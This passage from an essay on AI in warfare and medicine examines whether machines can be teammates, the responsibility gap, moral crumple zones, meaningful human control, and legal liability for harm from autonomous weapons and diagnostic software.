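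Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to the word "collaboration" in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaborators have a similar status as agents who can act intentionally and bear responsibility. A machine may have some freedom in how it pursues a goal, but at least one person always chooses the goal, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people working with the machine. At work, the machine usually serves the employer's interests. For example, a clinic could set its software to flag fewer images to save money on follow-up tests. A radiologist who thinks of the software as a colleague who shares her aims may not ask who chose the setting or why.

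This is a strong objection to Wood's language, since he asks handlers to view a system as an agent while saying that it is not one yet. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with dogs, because people also choose a working dog's tasks, and nobody thinks the dog has the same status as its handler.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather call these machines "supertools" or "tele-bots", meaning devices that people control. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do better. For example, one team designed a rescue robot to send its operators text messages about what its camera saw, although they would have learned more, and faster, from the video. Shneiderman also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates."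 They argued that the label leads people to expect a robot to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it can't. Nass's view is notable because his own studies had shown how readily people respond to computers socially.

Shneiderman's advice is mainly for designers, and he doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates. Wood is mostly concerned with how handlers see the machine, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Shneiderman also uses examples that suit his view, such as the da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon guides from a console throughout an operation. His view is harder to apply to a drone that has lost its link, because no one is guiding it.

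Conradie, Kempt and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two in *Collectives in cases of human-machine interaction*. They argue that people and machines can form a morally relevant collective if they interact closely enough, even though the machine bears no responsibility.

### What survives, and how to test it

Most of Wood's proposal would work just as well if people called the machine a tool. Handlers could still try to break it before anyone depends on it, decide when to let it act, and help investigate its failures. Wood's examples of people who sense that a machine is about to go wrong include pilots and tank commanders, whose machines are tools.

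Without the word "teammate", the proposal would lose the camaraderie that Wood hopes will take trust beyond performance, but that camaraderie might also make a soldier run through gunfire for a robot. The proposal would also lose the claim that seeing a machine as a teammate makes people more careful, though Wood offers no experimental evidence for it.

A trial could separate the effect of helping to train a system from the effect of hearing it called a teammate. Researchers might recruit 200 soldiers and have half of them help to train and break a targeting system. The other half would practise with the finished version for the same number of hours, so that extra practice couldn't explain any difference. In each half, instructors would call the system a teammate to 50 people and a tool to the other 50. Everyone would then judge 100 test cases, including 20 that the system got wrong.

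The researchers would record how often people accepted wrong outputs and how often they rejected right ones. In a simulation, they could also measure how much risk people took to recover a damaged robot. They could then update the software and repeat the test to see how much of the handlers' advantage remained. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, have already studied how team design affects AI-assisted triage in a pandemic, so a similar experiment looks feasible.

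Both comparisons would be between two groups of 100 people. If the share of wrong outputs that people accept has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. If the soldiers who had helped to break the system accepted fewer of its errors without rejecting more of its good advice, that would be good evidence for Wood's kind of training. If those who heard the word "teammate" judged no better and took more risks for the robot, armies should keep the training but stop using the word.

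## Who is responsible when a human-machine team causes harm?

Wood holds an AI's handler responsible for what it does, just as the handler of a combat assault dog is responsible for the dog's mistakes, because allowing for those mistakes is a core part of deciding when to take off the muzzle. An army could use this rule to decide whom to name as responsible in an accident report, but the rule doesn't show that the handler deserves blame. Some philosophers think that nobody deserves blame for the harm certain machines cause.

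### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user by providing instructions. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

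Machines that keep learning upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation rather than defects. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control over some of their actions to be responsible for them.

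Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, or the commander, who didn't choose the target, and that punishing a machine that can't suffer makes no sense. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

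The argument fits the mammogram software less well, because that software stops learning before it reaches the clinic. Matthias gives a medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits were known beforehand. But a program with known limits makes a roughly predictable number of errors. Somebody decides that this number is acceptable, and we can blame that person if the decision was careless. A responsibility gap remains only where everyone was careful and the harm happened anyway.

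Some writers see a responsibility gap simply because many people are involved. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that no single actor can definitively be responsible when developers, operators and the machine share the decision-making. Shared decision-making does make harm harder to investigate, but that is different from the problem Matthias raised. If a programmer hid a fault and an officer ignored a warning about it, both are to blame, and neither is less guilty because of the other.

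### Is the gap rare, harmless or closable?

Replying to fellow philosopher Isaac Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases one or more people are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying an autonomous weapon and for what follows. This is convincing when an officer launches a weapon he knows to be erratic, but less so when he had good test results and the weapon failed in a way no test had shown, because deploying something doesn't make a person blameworthy for every consequence.

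In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks why a gap would matter even if it existed. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had offered a related answer in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by comparing weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard of safety. If it collapses in a storm so rare that the standard reasonably did not cover it, the deaths are a tragedy, but nobody has done wrong. Sebastian Köhler makes the same point about police dogs and racehorses, whose handlers are to blame for an injury only if they neglected some precaution. Wood's own analogy therefore supports a weaker conclusion than his, because a dog handler who took proper care may have to explain a bite, and his employer may have to pay for it, even though the handler is not guilty of anything.

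It would be hasty, however, for an army or anyone else to call every such case an accident. Bridge engineers have long experience of storms and publish their standards, whereas an army may set the standard for a weapon in secret, and the people the weapon puts at risk have no say in it. Calling a death an accident is reasonable only if someone can show that the standard was high enough and that the weapon met it.

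Other writers try to close the gap. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Lawyers often favour strict liability, under which a maker or owner pays for harm even when not at fault. Both approaches ensure that someone answers to the victims, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty.

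Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon think the two sides often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions about the older question of whether people are responsible before anyone blames them or become responsible through our practices of blame. If our practices make people responsible, a society might close the gap by changing those practices. If responsibility comes first, new rules can settle who pays but not who deserves blame.

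A victim's family may demand an explanation, compensation, and punishment, and it helps to treat these separately. An army or a hospital can nearly always provide the first two. Only punishment requires a guilty person, and there may not be one.

### The nearest human

A family that wants someone punished may also see the wrong person punished. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

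The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 is a partial example. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Vasquez bore some blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management. The company had stopped putting a second operator in its cars and had done too little about people's known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

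*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) applies Elish's idea to armed forces. People will probably still think the human in the loop made the moral decision, even if he had little real influence on it. Bode's examples include air-defence operators with only seconds to authorise a shot. The Army board that recommended reprimanding an officer after the second Patriot shooting came close to treating him this way, because the Army had taught its crews so little about the system's errors.

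### Two conditions for meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to rule out both the missing culprit and the scapegoat, but for years its supporters said little about what it required. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
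- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A weapon that strikes a launcher after a school bus has stopped beside it fails the tracking condition, because it did not respond to its commander's strong reason to hold fire. It also fails the tracing condition if the commander expected to answer for the strike without understanding the weapon, and the engineers who understood it never expected to answer for a strike.

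Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, rejects tracking as a requirement. He imagines an office thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the heating to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. It has no information about a visiting colleague, whose medical condition makes the cold dangerous. Wood says he still controls the thermostat, even if he can only change it early in the morning, and that he is at fault for forgetting his visitor.

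In his view, people who cannot recall a weapon can still control it by limiting beforehand where it goes and what it may attack. He calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided, and "will-offloading" if the user leaves the decision to the system. He assumes throughout that armies are trying in good faith to obey the law.

The thermostat example does show that a person can control a machine that can't respond to moral reasons. But Wood could have known in the morning that his colleague was coming, whereas a commander can't know that a bus will stop beside the launcher at noon. Limits set beforehand can replace tracking for something like the warship's gun on an empty sea. Over a town, a geographic limit isn't enough to bring a weapon under meaningful control if the weapon can't respond to a bus.

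### Is it fair to blame the handler?

Wood's handler meets the tracing condition better than most operators. His training has given him a fair idea of where the system fails, and he knows in advance that he will answer for it. Wood also expects bad outcomes to become rarer when particular people are explicitly assigned to prevent them.

But a handler who understands a machine may still fail to stop it in time. In the invented range test, the best handler caught 15 of the weapon's 20 failures. He let it act in 160 runs, and it failed in five of them, or about 3 per cent. If one of those five failures had killed someone in a real attack, blaming him would be punishing bad luck, because he would have judged as well as anyone could expect of a skilled handler. It would be fair to blame him if he had noticed the weapon behaving oddly and launched it anyway.

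Suppose now that he has one minute to decide. If the enemy has set that pace by firing a missile, he can hardly be at fault for failing to make a ten-minute check. If his commander has set it, the commander should bear more of the blame. A commander who demands 60 decisions an hour from one officer has in effect decided, with plenty of time to think, that 54 of them will go without that check.

The handler's duty to halt a dangerous strike doesn't fully solve this problem, because he has little real power to refuse if he loses his post whenever he slows the unit down. He still bears some blame if he goes along with an attack he can see is unlawful. To find out who was at fault, investigators would need a record of how long he had to decide, what he knew about the system's tests and who set the pace. Without it, they may well blame the person who pressed the button.

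### Criminals, commanders and states

Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough under the law it applied, but that negligence was not. An officer who mistakenly approves a strike on a farm truck after a careful check is therefore not a criminal. But if he knows that four in five of the software's proposals are wrong and approves them all without checking, a prosecutor could make a strong case for recklessness.

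Under the principle of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable if his forces commit crimes that he knew or should have known about and he fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Oxford Political Review argues that autonomous weapons obscure this principle. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. If the handler made an honest mistake, his commander had no crime to prevent. A commander who let handlers launch recklessly for weeks would still be liable, and one who ordered an unlawful attack would himself be guilty of that crime, whatever weapon was used.

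A state can be responsible for harm even if no individual is, because its responsibility doesn't require a guilty mind. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. But the state must still have broken a rule, and an honest mistake after proper precautions may not break one. Victims also struggle to enforce the duty to compensate. When relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system, an American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. Four years later, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

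Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody committed a crime. This looks like the most promising reform, since it would compensate victims without falsely blaming a soldier. It would also give armies a financial reason to test their weapons. Its weakness is that the states most likely to use such weapons would have to agree to it.

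### Who is liable in medicine?

Patients have better legal routes than civilians in war, mainly through negligence claims. Using AI doesn't change the standard of care, so a doctor can be negligent for following its bad advice or for rejecting its good advice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen point out that American law protects doctors who keep to standard care. The legally safest way for doctors to use AI is therefore to confirm what they would have done anyway, even when the AI could have led them to do better.

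Juries may be more likely to blame a doctor for missing something if an AI detected it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. Radiologists who learn of such results may recall patients whom an AI has flagged, even when they believe the flag is false.

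A patient can also sue the maker. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The maker is also liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

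A patient would find it very hard to prove a defect in an opaque system, so the directive lets courts order the maker to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, and a defect is likely, a court can presume the defect. Makers keep some defences. In most countries, for example, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

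Some makers accept liability voluntarily. The company behind the autonomous retinal device has said it takes responsibility for the device's diagnoses when clinics use it as approved, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept such liability. That seems right, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the machine's mistakes.

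### The mammogram marked clear

Suppose screening software marks a woman's mammogram clear, the radiologist agrees, and fourteen months later she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. A court will want to know how the delay harmed her before it asks who was at fault. The rules on this differ between countries, and some are harsh. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligent delay had cut an English patient's chance of recovery from 42 to 25 per cent. The patient lost his claim for that reduced chance because he would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment.

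If the woman can show that the delay harmed her, the next question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. Experts who know where it is will find it much more easily than the radiologist could have. A fairer test would be to mix the old image with a hundred others and show them to ten radiologists. If eight of them miss the tumour, the original radiologist was probably not negligent. If nine find it, the software's failure to flag the tumour is a poor defence, because her job was to look for herself.

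If the clinic had cut her reading time so far that she couldn't look properly at images marked clear, much of the moral blame belongs to the managers, though she may still have fallen below the legal standard. In many countries the clinic, as her employer, would pay damages for her negligence. But her professional regulator could still investigate her, and she could end up taking the blame for a decision about staffing.

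The clinic may also have been negligent itself. In the invented programme, the software wrongly clears about six women with cancer a year. Suppose that number rises to 15 after the clinic buys a new scanner. If the scanner had made no difference, 15 or more would occur by chance only about once in 700 years, so the clinic would have good reason to suspect the software. But it might learn of those cancers only over the next two years. The clinic would have little excuse for not testing the software on images from the new scanner before relying on it, as a careful clinic would have done.

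The maker's liability depends on what it promised. A single miss doesn't prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect software that finds 90 per cent of cancers to find them all. If the software finds only 60 per cent on a scanner that the maker listed as compatible, it is probably defective. If the clinic ignored a warning not to use that scanner, the fault is mainly the clinic's. If an overnight update caused the drop, the maker is liable for the update. Under the directive, the maker can't reduce what it owes the woman by pointing out that the radiologist missed the tumour too, though it and the clinic can argue afterwards about how to split the compensation.

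The tumour may also have been too faint for most radiologists to see, even though the clinic had checked the software properly and it performed as well as promised. Then nobody was at fault and the product was not defective, so the woman may get nothing in a country that compensates only for fault or defects. Matthias described this gap, but women whose cancers are missed by two careful radiologists are in the same position. When the clinic chose to use the software, however, it could predict about six such cases a year. It could set aside money for these women and compensate them without first finding someone to blame, as insurance schemes already do for some medical injuries.
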